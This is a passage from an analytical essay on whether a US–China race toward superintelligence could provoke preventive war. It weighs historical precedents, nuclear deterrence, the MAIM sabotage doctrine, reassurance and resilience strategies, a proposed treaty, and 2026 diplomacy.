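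The parallel is weaker in other ways. The Soviet Union had been a nuclear power for 20 years and was far stronger than China. It also wanted talks about the border, which China could easily accept because talks didn't commit it to moving the border. A lagging state in an AI race would want the leader to slow or stop its research, which the leader would find much harder to accept.

### Two strikes that Washington decided against

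American intelligence predicted that China would test its first nuclear bomb in 1963 or 1964, according to The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017). This gave the Kennedy administration a deadline several years ahead. One of Kennedy's advisers recalled that the president thought the test would probably be "the most significant and worst event of the 1960s".

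*Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) uses declassified documents to describe the planning. Kennedy mused about sending "an anonymous airplane" to destroy the Chinese facilities. His officials tried to persuade the Soviet Union to join in, drew up contingency plans for air attacks, and discussed a commando raid with the government on Taiwan. Under his successor, Lyndon Johnson, the Joint Chiefs of Staff studied options that included nuclear weapons. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free* reports that the national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote "I'm for this" on a memo about a possible strike.

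Some officials feared what would happen if they did nothing. The Irish Times' *Military action to curb China's power debated* quotes a Pentagon report warning that any serious conflict with a nuclear-armed China could mean 100 million deaths. But in late 1963 Robert Johnson, a State Department official, concluded that a Chinese bomb would not pose a major threat to American interests or change the balance of power in East Asia. He also showed that attacking without Soviet support would do heavy political damage. The Soviet Union was still refusing to help in 1964, and President Johnson, who was running for election, wanted to avoid a confrontation. China tested its bomb on 16 October.

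The forecast was accurate and the main sites were partly visible from the air, so a theory based on deadlines alone would predict an attack. But the government's view of how much the bomb mattered changed. This supports Burdette and Demelash's emphasis on the expected power shift. It also suggests that a calm official analysis of what AGI could do might prevent a war, if the analysis were right and the president believed it. However, Washington had poor intelligence on the programme. American analysts had expected a plutonium bomb, and Burr and Richelson report that China's use of enriched uranium startled them.

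The United States had a stronger military position against the Soviet Union in the late 1940s, when it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy told Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours that it held back from attacking partly because of political and moral limits. Leaders doubted that the public would tolerate a surprise nuclear attack, and they did not want another war or to be seen as the aggressor. NSC-68, a 1950 policy paper for President Truman, also rejected preventive war partly because an atomic attack would probably not make the Soviet Union surrender, and Soviet forces could still overrun most of Europe and Asia.

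Neither American case closely resembles a confrontation between two nuclear powers. China had no bomb to retaliate with before October 1964, and the Soviet Union had none before August 1949 and few for some years afterwards. Washington's restraint even then may suggest that a government facing a large nuclear arsenal would be more cautious still. But American leaders could also expect to remain secure after their rivals got the bomb, because they would still have their own. A laggard that expected AI to cancel its nuclear deterrent could not expect to stay secure if it held back.

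In 1949, 1964 and 1969, the government considering an attack was much stronger than its target. These cases are therefore better evidence of whether the United States might attack a Chinese programme that was catching up than of whether China would attack while it was behind.

### Would nuclear weapons hold a laggard back?

Burdette and Demelash consider preventive war over AI unlikely. Nuclear weapons give a lagging state two reasons to be patient. They make it extremely dangerous to attack another nuclear power, and they protect the lagging state if the leader gets AGI. Fearon illustrates the second reason with North Korea, which has a tiny economy but is quite secure against invasion by much richer countries because it has nuclear weapons. If nuclear weapons continue to provide that security, China would lose influence and wealth by losing the AI race, but not its independence.

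Fearon compares a war without nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins. A confrontation between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. The side that cares more can win, even if it is weaker. This protects a lagging state that is defending its survival. But it could also encourage that state to attack, if the state thinks it cares more about avoiding subjugation than the leader does about keeping its research on schedule.

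Rendall and colleagues also find such an attack hard to imagine, but they don't rule it out, because the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba in 1962. Kennedy put the chance that the crisis would lead to nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security*. The most worried government in the earlier table on acceptable risk would accept 38%, which is within Kennedy's range.

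The Cuban missile crisis is good evidence that a government will run a very high risk of nuclear war when it thinks the stakes are high enough, but weaker evidence that it would start by bombing. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike on the missiles. The two sides then made a deal in which the Soviet Union removed its missiles from Cuba, and the United States promised not to invade the island and privately agreed to withdraw its own missiles from Turkey. The United States could photograph the missiles and watch them leave, whereas a laggard would have no equally clear way to check that a leader had given up superintelligence.

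Rendall and his co-authors give another reason for doubt. Superintelligence is still only a theoretical possibility, and policymakers with no experience of it may dismiss it as science fiction. Their scepticism could disappear quickly if AI systems began to make obvious and rapid progress.

An invented example shows why a laggard might underestimate the danger of a strike.

| Stage reached | Chance of going on to the next stage | Chance of nuclear war from here |
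|---|---|---|
| Open strike on AI sites | 80% (retaliation) | 1.6% |
| Retaliation | 40% (wider attacks on armed forces) | 2% |
| Wider attacks | 50% (nuclear alerts) | 5% |
| Nuclear alerts | 10% (nuclear war) | 10% |

A single strike has a 1.6% chance of ending in nuclear war, but it would probably not delay the leader for long. If the laggard needed ten strikes, each with the same independent risk, the total risk would be 15%. If fear that AI had weakened one side's arsenal raised the probability of the last step from 10% to 30%, the risk would be nearly 5% for one strike and 39% for ten. Even the most worried government in the earlier table would then be better off not attacking.

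Real strikes would not be independent, since each would make both governments angrier or more exhausted. The example also leaves out the damage from a major conventional war, which on these numbers follows about a third of first strikes. But the example helps explain how both sides of the debate could be partly right. The danger of a full campaign could deter a laggard that thought ahead, while one that considered only the first strike might accept the risk.

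### Could AI disarm a nuclear power?

Nuclear weapons can restrain the two sides only if the weapons would survive an attack. In the same interview, Nikita Lalwani, also of the Carnegie Endowment, describes three ways to defeat a rival's second-strike capability. A state could destroy all the rival's nuclear weapons at once, disable the networks that carry launch orders, or build missile defences good enough to stop the retaliation. Better AI would probably help with each, for example by finding patterns in satellite images faster than human analysts can.

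The attacker's main problem is that so many things have to go right. Suppose a disarming attack depends on 100 separate steps, each with a 99% chance of success. The chance that all of them succeed is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. Even if each step were 99.9% reliable, the chance of at least one failure would be about one in ten. Winter-Levy notes that one submarine could carry as many as 200 warheads, so missing a single submarine could be enough to rule out victory. The attacker also can't rehearse against the real target, so even the 99% figure is a guess.

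Fearon adds that the defender can make the problem harder at much lower cost by using decoys, moving weapons at random, and disconnecting their controls from outside networks. An attacker could probably disable those controls only temporarily, so it would also have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. A defender facing good missile defences could build more missiles or use other means of delivery. AI would help the defender too, since it can create convincing false signals as well as detect real ones.

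He also objects to the common practice of assuming that a superintelligence could have any ability the laws of physics allow. On that assumption, he argues, no defence is ever good enough, and the only rational policy is to destroy AI research everywhere at once. He prefers to ask what even a superintelligence would struggle to do. Rendall and his co-authors are less sure that people can answer this, and compare the attempt to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them.

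Pimpale makes the most detailed opposing case in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* He agrees that today's missile defences are far too weak and that defenders have many countermeasures. But he thinks a state with a large AI lead could improve its methods faster than its rival could adapt, and could cheaply build defences able to stop the few missiles that survived a first strike. He estimates that this would take two to five years once the lead was large enough. He assesses only whether a disarming attack is technically feasible, not whether any leader would order one.

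The disagreement depends mostly on how fast AI improves. Winter-Levy accepts that a dangerous "window of vulnerability" could open if one state's AI improved faster than its rivals could adjust their forces. He thinks some advances would give little warning, because a country could get much better at analysing the intelligence it already collects without building anything that others can see. But rivals could see large missile defences or undersea sensor networks being built. Delaney similarly expects China to have time to respond if the transition to superintelligence takes months or years.

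Fearon has the better argument about the next few years. The attacker needs near-certainty, so the defender only has to create doubt, and factories still take time to turn designs into working weapons. Pimpale's argument is harder to dismiss over a longer period. But if a leader needs two to five years to build the means of disarming its rival, the rival may notice and have that long to consider a preventive strike. Katzke and Futerman see this danger in slow, visible progress towards dominance.

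The laggard's fear of losing its nuclear deterrent could lead to war even if AI could never give the leader the power to disarm it. Brundage, in the collection from Perry World House and RAND, warns that a state may feel it has to strike first if it believes its rival is close to neutralising its deterrent. Nobody can test a disarming attack, so neither side can be sure whether it would work. Lalwani doubts that an American president would trust an AI system that reported the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Chinese officials could not count on the president's distrust, especially if American companies and politicians were boasting about what their AI could do.

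### Taiwan as another route to war

The United States and China could go to war over Taiwan even if neither planned to attack the other's data centres. China claims the island, whose factories make a large share of the world's advanced chips. Beijing could cut off much of America's supply by blockading or invading the island, without firing at American territory.

A blockade of Taiwan that cut off all the leader's new chips would do more to close the gap in computing capacity than a single strike on existing data centres. If the leader had 10 units of capacity and the laggard had 1, and the laggard kept doubling its capacity every year with chips from its own factories, it would catch up in a little over three years. But the leader would keep its existing capacity, which might be enough to take it past the threshold in the meantime. It could also get some chips from factories elsewhere, such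 as the one Taiwan's largest chipmaker has opened in Arizona, while China could lose imports of its own. A blockade would therefore make little sense to a laggard that expected to run out of time within a year.

AI could also give Beijing a reason to invade Taiwan sooner. Goldstein and Salib argue that a state with AGI might win conventional wars over lesser stakes even if nuclear weapons still protected its rivals' homelands. A Chinese government that expected the United States to gain this advantage might decide to invade first. Fearon guesses that AI will favour defenders on the battlefield, because attacking forces have to expose themselves as they advance. If he is right, and Taiwan and its partners adopted AI weapons quickly, an invasion would become harder every year. But he also sees a danger that better targeting could help China disable American forces in the western Pacific at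 the start of an attack.

During a war over Taiwan, AI facilities could be attacked for ordinary military reasons. Mueller expects that either side might strike the other's AI industry to weaken it or to force concessions. The early opportunities to stop would already have passed, because the two sides would be fighting and their nuclear forces might be on alert. A strike on a data centre that might have led to a diplomatic protest in peacetime could then look like preparation for a much worse attack.

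No treaty obliges the United States to defend Taiwan, so an American president could decide to stay out. The AI race makes this less likely, because the more Washington believes that advanced chips will determine the balance of power, the less willing it will be to let China control the factories that make them.

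## Can threats of sabotage keep the peace, or does reassurance work better?

A strike on AI sites could grow into a war that neither side wanted, so the leader and the laggard would both benefit from an arrangement that made a strike less likely. Hendrycks and his co-authors would rely on threats of sabotage to deter any state from seeking dominance. Patell and Guest would have the leader convince its rivals that they could survive its success. Other proposals would make AI programmes too hard to destroy, or ban superintelligence by treaty.

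### What MAIM proposes

When Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed Mutual Assured AI Malfunction in March 2025, they said that it already describes the position of the AI superpowers, since each could sabotage the other's projects fairly easily and would try to stop the other from gaining a monopoly on superintelligence. They also said that governments could make this situation stable. One can accept the first claim and reject the second.

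The threat is supposed to work because a leader has little reason to start a project it expects to lose. Rivals would begin with spying and covert interference, and turn to open cyberattacks or physical strikes only if the leader continued. To make this safer, Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to agree on a clear escalation ladder, so that the leader recognises a small act of sabotage as a warning. They would also put large data centres far from cities, so that an attack killed few people, and give rivals some view into them to prevent mistaken attacks.

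*AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025), a reply to critics, adds that states should avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals see the protection as a drastic escalation. The leading state would therefore have to deliberately leave its most valuable research somewhat exposed.

Moving data centres away from cities would make an attack on them less likely to kill thousands of people and start a war, but that would also make the attack easier for a government to order.

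There is little public evidence that MAIM already describes reality. Mazarr wrote in February 2026 that neither the American nor the Chinese government seemed to be thinking this way. American officials assumed that they were ahead and could stay there, while Chinese experts mostly saw a gradual competition in which putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model. Hendrycks and Khoja had argued in September 2025 that intelligence agencies spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks against it even when the stakes are low, because that is their job. This is a good reason to think both countries have some means of sabotage, but it doesn't show that either has decided when to use them.

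### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name is a play on Mutual Assured Destruction (MAD), under which a country hit by a nuclear attack destroys the attacker in return. Under MAIM the rival acts before anyone has attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja call this preemption and compare it to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, though "prevention" is again the better word. They think this difference from MAD answers several objections. For example, they argue that the victim doesn't need to know who sabotaged its project, because the fear of losing the project deters it either way.

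Mazarr thinks MAIM reverses the logic of MAD. MAD kept the peace because neither side could disarm the other by striking first, so neither had a reason to hurry. MAIM would make it permanent policy to be ready to strike first.

The two threats also differ enormously in size. Suppose a successful bid for superintelligence is worth 10 more to the leader than holding back, and getting caught is worth *L* less. The bid is then worthwhile if the leader's chance of getting away with it exceeds *L* / (10 + *L*).

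| What the leader suffers if its rival catches it | Cost (*L*) | Chance of success that makes a bid worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear retaliation | 1,000 | Over 99% |
| Loss of the project and much of its ordinary AI industry | 5 | Over 33% |
| Loss of the project and a little more | 1 | Over 9% |
| Nothing it wouldn't have lost by holding back | 0 | Any chance at all |

The last row resembles an objection by Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at RAND. They argue that a state which halts its AI programme loses about as much as one whose programme is sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope. This probably overstates the problem. Hendrycks and Khoja mainly want to deter fully autonomous AI research, and a leader that gave this up could keep its ordinary AI industry, which a physical attack might destroy. The second row may be more realistic. Even then, a leader with a one-in-three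 chance of success would be tempted to carry on, and an attack that ruined a large industry would be very hard to present as a warning.

### The dispute with RAND

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr doubt that the threat is credible, partly because neither country could hit enough targets without using nuclear weapons. Mazarr adds that a leader that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could use it to prevent the attack. Fear of sabotage might therefore make the leader hurry.

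The RAND critics also said that even a credible threat might not deter a rival. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even against a leader that refuses to stop. Such a leader would have to spend money on defences that it could have spent on research. If it ignored warnings and rejected requests for transparency, its rivals would learn that its intentions were hostile, and could then justifiably consider what Hendrycks and Khoja call "sober next steps". This is a reasonable case for gradual pressure, but by then a lagging rival would have confirmed its worst fear and used up its milder options, which is when the bargaining theory predicts a preventive war. Hendrycks and Khoja don't believe that a leader would continue if its rivals responded this way.

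The critics also see no clear threshold at which a rival should act. Hendrycks and Khoja propose "intelligence recursion", the point at which AI systems carry out AI research entirely by themselves. David Abecassis, another critic, fears that this could lead to superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for a rival to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put it at months to years, and that governments with good verification could agree on earlier red lines.

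MAIM's proponents add that a red line can deter without being exact. American generals have indicated that a destructive enough cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have never said how destructive, yet no cyberattack has taken down the American power grid. The comparison is weaker than MAIM's proponents suggest, because everyone would notice a national blackout within minutes and the attacker would know what it had done, whereas AI systems take over research gradually, inside private companies. If METR was roughly right in guessing that AI was behind most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, a company could approach full automation without its own staff agreeing on when it got there. The guest commentary in AI Frontiers makes the related objection that such progress is harder to observe reliably than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

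The third complaint is that MAIM would keep both sides constantly suspicious of each other. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that this danger comes from the race itself, because poor information and sudden breakthroughs would push states towards early attacks with or without a doctrine of sabotage. They think a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might even choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

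The danger doesn't depend on MAIM, since a sudden shift in power can cause a war without any announced threat. But an announced threat could make things worse, because a leader that expects sabotage is more likely to mistake an ordinary technical failure for it. The two sides also disagree about how dangerous the race would be without MAIM. If superintelligence arrives as gradually as Mazarr expects, no single moment will offer total dominance, and standing threats would create a crisis without preventing one. If he is wrong, he is asking the lagging state to stay calm while it loses the race.

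Rehman and his colleagues call the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja think the bid for total dominance deserves that description, and that sabotage would be self-defence. They expect international norms to change as officials come to understand the stakes, and note that people in 1930 would have found mutual assured destruction absurd. Norms had not changed much by September 2026, judging by the Shanghai news site Guancha's critical response to Stokes's report.

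MAIM would give a laggard a series of earlier, smaller decisions instead of one last chance to stop the leader. That could be an improvement, because a government that can still send a warning is under less pressure to order a large attack. Better transparency would also make mistaken attacks less likely. But MAIM deliberately leaves AI sites exposed, which keeps the gain from striking high, so peace would depend on the leader never testing the threat.

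A leading state could offer transparency to reassure its rivals, even without a threat of sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that states would do so without strong pressure, and the history of arms control gives their view some support.

### Promising not to dominate

Patell and Guest propose that the United States commit not to threaten its adversaries' survival, even if AI made this easy. Hendrycks and Khoja dismiss such promises, saying that an American assurance of peaceful intentions would not comfort Russia. Patell and Guest object that this overlooks the possibility of building trust deliberately.

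They expect some Americans to see restraint as a favour to an enemy. They answer that avoiding a preventive war is in the United States' own interest, because such a war would do it enormous harm even if it won. At times during the Cold War, Washington designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable, even though this somewhat reduced its ability to win a nuclear war.

Making a promise requires no sacrifice, so the leader has to back it with something that does. Patell and Guest model this as a game in which the leader is either restrained or aggressive, and only the leader knows which. The leader sends a signal, and the laggard then decides whether to attack. If it doesn't, the leader gains a decisive strategic advantage and chooses whether to use it against the laggard.

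In this game, a leader can't show that it is sincere just by spending money. An aggressive leader gains even more than a restrained one from avoiding an early war, because it is waiting for the chance to dominate everyone, so it will pay at least as much to appear harmless. The laggard therefore learns nothing from the payment, and the payment doesn't change what the leader will want to do later.

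A penalty for breaking the promise is more useful. If the penalty at least equals what an aggressive leader would gain from domination, even that leader will keep its word, and the laggard need not attack. But a penalty that large is hard to find. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country seemed to benefit. Other governments usually punish a cheating state in later dealings, but a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need anything from them. Patell and Guest call this the "power shift" problem.

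The "type shift" problem is the possibility, mentioned earlier, that the leader's officials or their aims will change. In the model, suppose that there is a probability *p* that a restrained leader turns aggressive before it gains its advantage. The laggard keeps the peace only if

*p* ≤ *c* / *V*,

where *c* is what a preventive war would cost it and *V* is what it would lose by being dominated. If war costs 40 and domination 100, the laggard can live with a 40% chance that the leader will change for the worse. This also means that a good record is worth only so much, because the laggard may fully trust today's president and still attack.

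### Ways to make the promise believable

Some of the measures that Patell and Guest suggest would need no new technology. AI companies could add respect for other countries' sovereignty to the documents that set out how their models should behave. Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike, and close the gaps that let a president keep some covert operations from most of its members. The government could appoint officials with a long record of caution about using force. None of these would be enough alone, and a few could backfire. New rules for secret weapons derived from AI, for instance, might convince Beijing that such weapons were coming.

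The more speculative measures are meant to create a penalty large enough to matter. The United States could house many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy them. The United States could keep using the chips indefinitely under this arrangement, whereas a deposit of money would protect the lagging state only until it was repaid. But a country with superhuman AI might take the chips back by force, or be rich enough by then to afford losing them.

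Another idea is to make the punishment automatic, for example by cutting the power to important military data centres if the United States attacked first. Under the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, United Nations sanctions would similarly return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. The leader would find it harder to talk its way out of an automatic penalty, but a false alarm could set it off, and a rival might try to cause one.

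Patell and Guest also consider "foreclosure guarantees", which would remove the option of domination. The United States might build only AI systems that are unable to help it dominate another country, or that would refuse to. This would be the best protection for a lagging state, which wouldn't have to trust anyone's intentions.

This guarantee would also be the hardest to provide. Developers can't yet reliably make their models refuse forbidden requests. The laggard would have to check that the systems it knew about were harmless and that there were no secret ones. The guarantee would have to hold when one generation of AI helped to build the next. Even a system that refused to design weapons might make scientific discoveries that people could turn into weapons. A leader that solved these problems by banning its AI from all such research would give up much of what it wanted AI for.

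### Why modest reassurance may be enough

A lagging state that was certain the US would dominate and meant it harm would need an almost perfect guarantee. Patell and Guest expect a real government to be unsure of both, and of whether AI can give anyone a decisive advantage.

The table shows the effect of these doubts using the figures above, where the laggard attacks if it thinks the chance of being dominated is more than 40%. It gives the highest chance of American aggression, if the United States gains the advantage, that the laggard can expect without attacking.

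| Chance that such an advantage is possible | Chance that the United States gets it, if it is | Highest chance of aggression the laggard can accept |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 40% |
| 80% | 80% | 63% |
| 60% | 70% | 95% |
| 50% | 60% | 100% |

In the second row, a laggard that put the chance of aggression at 70% would attack, but a small drop in that estimate, to 60%, would be enough to stop it. In the last row, the leader doesn't need to offer any reassurance. The leader's promise may not have to be permanent. If the laggard expects to catch up within ten years, or to gain some other advantage, it only needs to believe that it will be safe until then.

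The table also shows when reassurance would get harder. As AI improves, the laggard is likely to move up from the bottom rows, so a promise that was good enough one year may be too weak the next. The leader would have to strengthen its commitments just as it came closer to an advantage it might want to use. This is a good reason to start early, while small steps still make a difference. Patell and Guest warn that the leader may not find out whether its promises have convinced anyone until it is too late.

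Restraint makes the date on which the leader crosses the threshold matter less to the laggard, even though it doesn't change that date. In the earlier timing example, the laggard expected to lose 200 if the leader crossed first and 160 if it struck. Suppose that half of the 160 came from a 40% chance that the strike would fail. If reassurance cut the expected loss from a crossing to 160, the expected loss from striking would fall to 80 + 0.4 × 160 = 144. The laggard would then strike only if the yearly chance of a crossing were above 90%, up from 40%. A fairly modest improvement in its prospects would therefore make it wait unless it was almost sure that the leader was about to cross.

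### Riding it out

A leader can also make an attack less worthwhile by making its AI programme harder to destroy. This is part of the Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller recommend to the United States and which aims neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down. They take their inspiration from the developments that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry. Mazarr, who favours a similar approach, says the true source of peace then was guaranteed retaliation, which was possible because each side's forces could survive a first strike. He would hide, disperse and defend AI sites, and build enough spare capacity to keep working after an attack.

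Resilience and restraint reinforce each other. Take the example where the laggard loses 40 from war and 100 from domination. If a strike is certain to remove the danger, the laggard attacks when the chance of domination is above 40%. If a strike has only a 50% chance of removing the danger, and otherwise leaves it unchanged, the laggard attacks only when the chance of domination is above 80%. If a strike's chance of success is 40% or less, the laggard never attacks.

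Rideout therefore conflicts with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja want AI projects to stay vulnerable so that the threat of sabotage is credible, and they warn that an opaque, heavily protected race would cause panic. Frelinger and Mueller want the American programme to be able to survive an attack. A leader can't fully do both, although it could protect its ordinary AI services while keeping its most advanced research visible.

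The warning about panic is most convincing while the leader is still making its programme resilient. A laggard that sees the leader starting to disperse its data centres has a new reason to hurry, since a strike that might succeed this year might fail next year. Once resilience is in place, it removes the laggard's deadline for attacking, but the process of building it could create an earlier deadline. The leader could reduce this danger by dispersing new capacity as it is built, instead of suddenly moving everything, and by explaining what it is doing.

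Mazarr would combine resilience with formal commitments by both countries not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that the two countries trust each other too little for such pledges to solve the problem, and sees them as a base for further measures. The pledges would still address the danger that a state with AGI may attack to keep its monopoly, and MAIM mostly does not address this danger.

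The other half of Rideout is preparing to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons. This would help a laggard at least as much as a leader if it kept the laggard's nuclear forces safe, but Washington may see the same precautions as preparations for war.

*Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026), a RAND paper, gives a lagging government another reason for patience. Jackson argues that countries are in a long competition to gain the most from AI, net of the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. He draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that serious accidents are normal in complex technological systems. In the paper's middle scenarios, even a modest advantage in resilience could let a country that lost the race to advanced AI pull ahead later.

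A government that believed this would have no reason to fear missing its last chance, because crossing the threshold first would not settle the contest. This view is plausible if AI spreads slowly and causes many accidents. It would not reassure a government that expected an intelligence explosion to end the competition within a year or two, and such a government is the most likely to consider a strike.

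### A treaty that permits attacks

All of these proposals assume that somebody may build superintelligence. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose stopping everyone from building it, possibly for decades. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which believes that superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. Abecassis is the critic who doubted that MAIM would leave rivals enough time to respond.

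The draft treaty would ban any training run that used more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, which is less than developers used for several well-known models of 2025. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring. Owners would have to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth about $500,000 in 2025) in a monitored facility. The treaty would also restrict research on better algorithms, because they reduce the computing needed for a given ability. If that amount kept falling threefold each year, a permitted run in three years could match one that needs 27 times as much computing today.

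Article XII lets any member respond to cheating with "Protective Actions" when there is credible evidence that a state is trying to build superintelligence. These include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military attacks on AI hardware. They must be necessary and proportionate, and should normally come only after sanctions and other peaceful measures. The attacker must explain publicly what it is attacking and what would make it stop. It may not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members promise not to retaliate, and a council led by the United States and China reviews the attack afterwards.

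The rule covers countries that never joined and members that leave. A departing state must give 12 months' notice and, during that time, give up its large groups of AI chips or make them permanently unusable.

Like MAIM, the treaty relies on the threat of sabotage, but it would make it much easier for governments to tell when a rival had crossed the line. Its threshold is an amount of computation, which is easier to define than an intelligence recursion, and inspectors would be present in the large data centres. If the treaty worked, neither country would approach the threshold, so neither would face a deadline to act. Scher and colleagues mainly worry about losing control of AI, but their treaty would also remove a lagging state's fear of domination.

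The danger would return quickly if the treaty failed. Countries would keep their existing chips, so a government that broke the rules might need little time to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues note that building it might take a decade or more if the world destroyed its AI chips and the factories that make them, but they chose to keep the chips for their peaceful uses. A notice of withdrawal could also give other countries an exact deadline for acting, unless the departing state actually handed over its chips.

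The treaty's weakest part is enforcement against a great power. Its council starts with only the United States and China as members and must approve special inspections of suspected sites by consensus, which seems to let either country block an inspection of itself. Each would then have to rely on its own spies, who are meant to play a large part under the treaty anyway. A promise not to retaliate also faces the commitment problem, because an American president whose country had just been bombed would be under enormous pressure to respond, whatever an earlier president had signed.

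Article XII might work better against a smaller country, which could not threaten both superpowers. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will for such a treaty doesn't exist yet. They suggest smaller first steps, including AI hotlines between officials in Washington and Beijing.

### Talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026

The two governments took a step of this kind in September 2026. After a summit that month, the United States announced a regular dialogue with China on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*.

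Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterwards that they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026), China said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said that the leaders had also agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...* (November 2026) notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement.

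The incident channel is the most useful of these for preventing a strike. If a training run failed mysteriously, or an AI agent broke into a foreign network by accident, officials could ask the other side about it before deciding that they were under attack. The answer might be a lie, but they would not have to assume the worst. The channel doesn't show a lagging state how close the leader is to the threshold, and it doesn't reduce what that state could gain from a strike.

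Keeping humans in control addresses only one of the fears that could lead to an attack, which is that an AI will escape its makers. It would not reassure a government that fears the leading state will use a perfectly obedient superintelligence to dominate its rivals. Neither side has announced a limit on how capable its AI may become or made any promise about how it would use a decisive advantage, so the talks have not changed the deadline by which a lagging state would have to act.

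Patell and Guest would call most of this cheap talk, since neither president gives up much by saying it. But they think regular diplomacy is still useful because it gives each side some evidence of what the other wants and builds contacts that the two governments could later use to negotiate stronger commitments. It can also show the leader whether its reassurances are working. Repeated meetings help with the type shift problem, because each one is a chance to check whether the other side's aims have changed.

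But in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting, Washington moved to cut off China's access to smuggled and rented chips and to the outputs of American models. Chinese officials could easily give more weight to those measures, which immediately hurt Chinese companies, than to an unwritten agreement about guardrails. Trump's term also ends in January 2029, and his successor would find an unwritten agreement easy to ignore.
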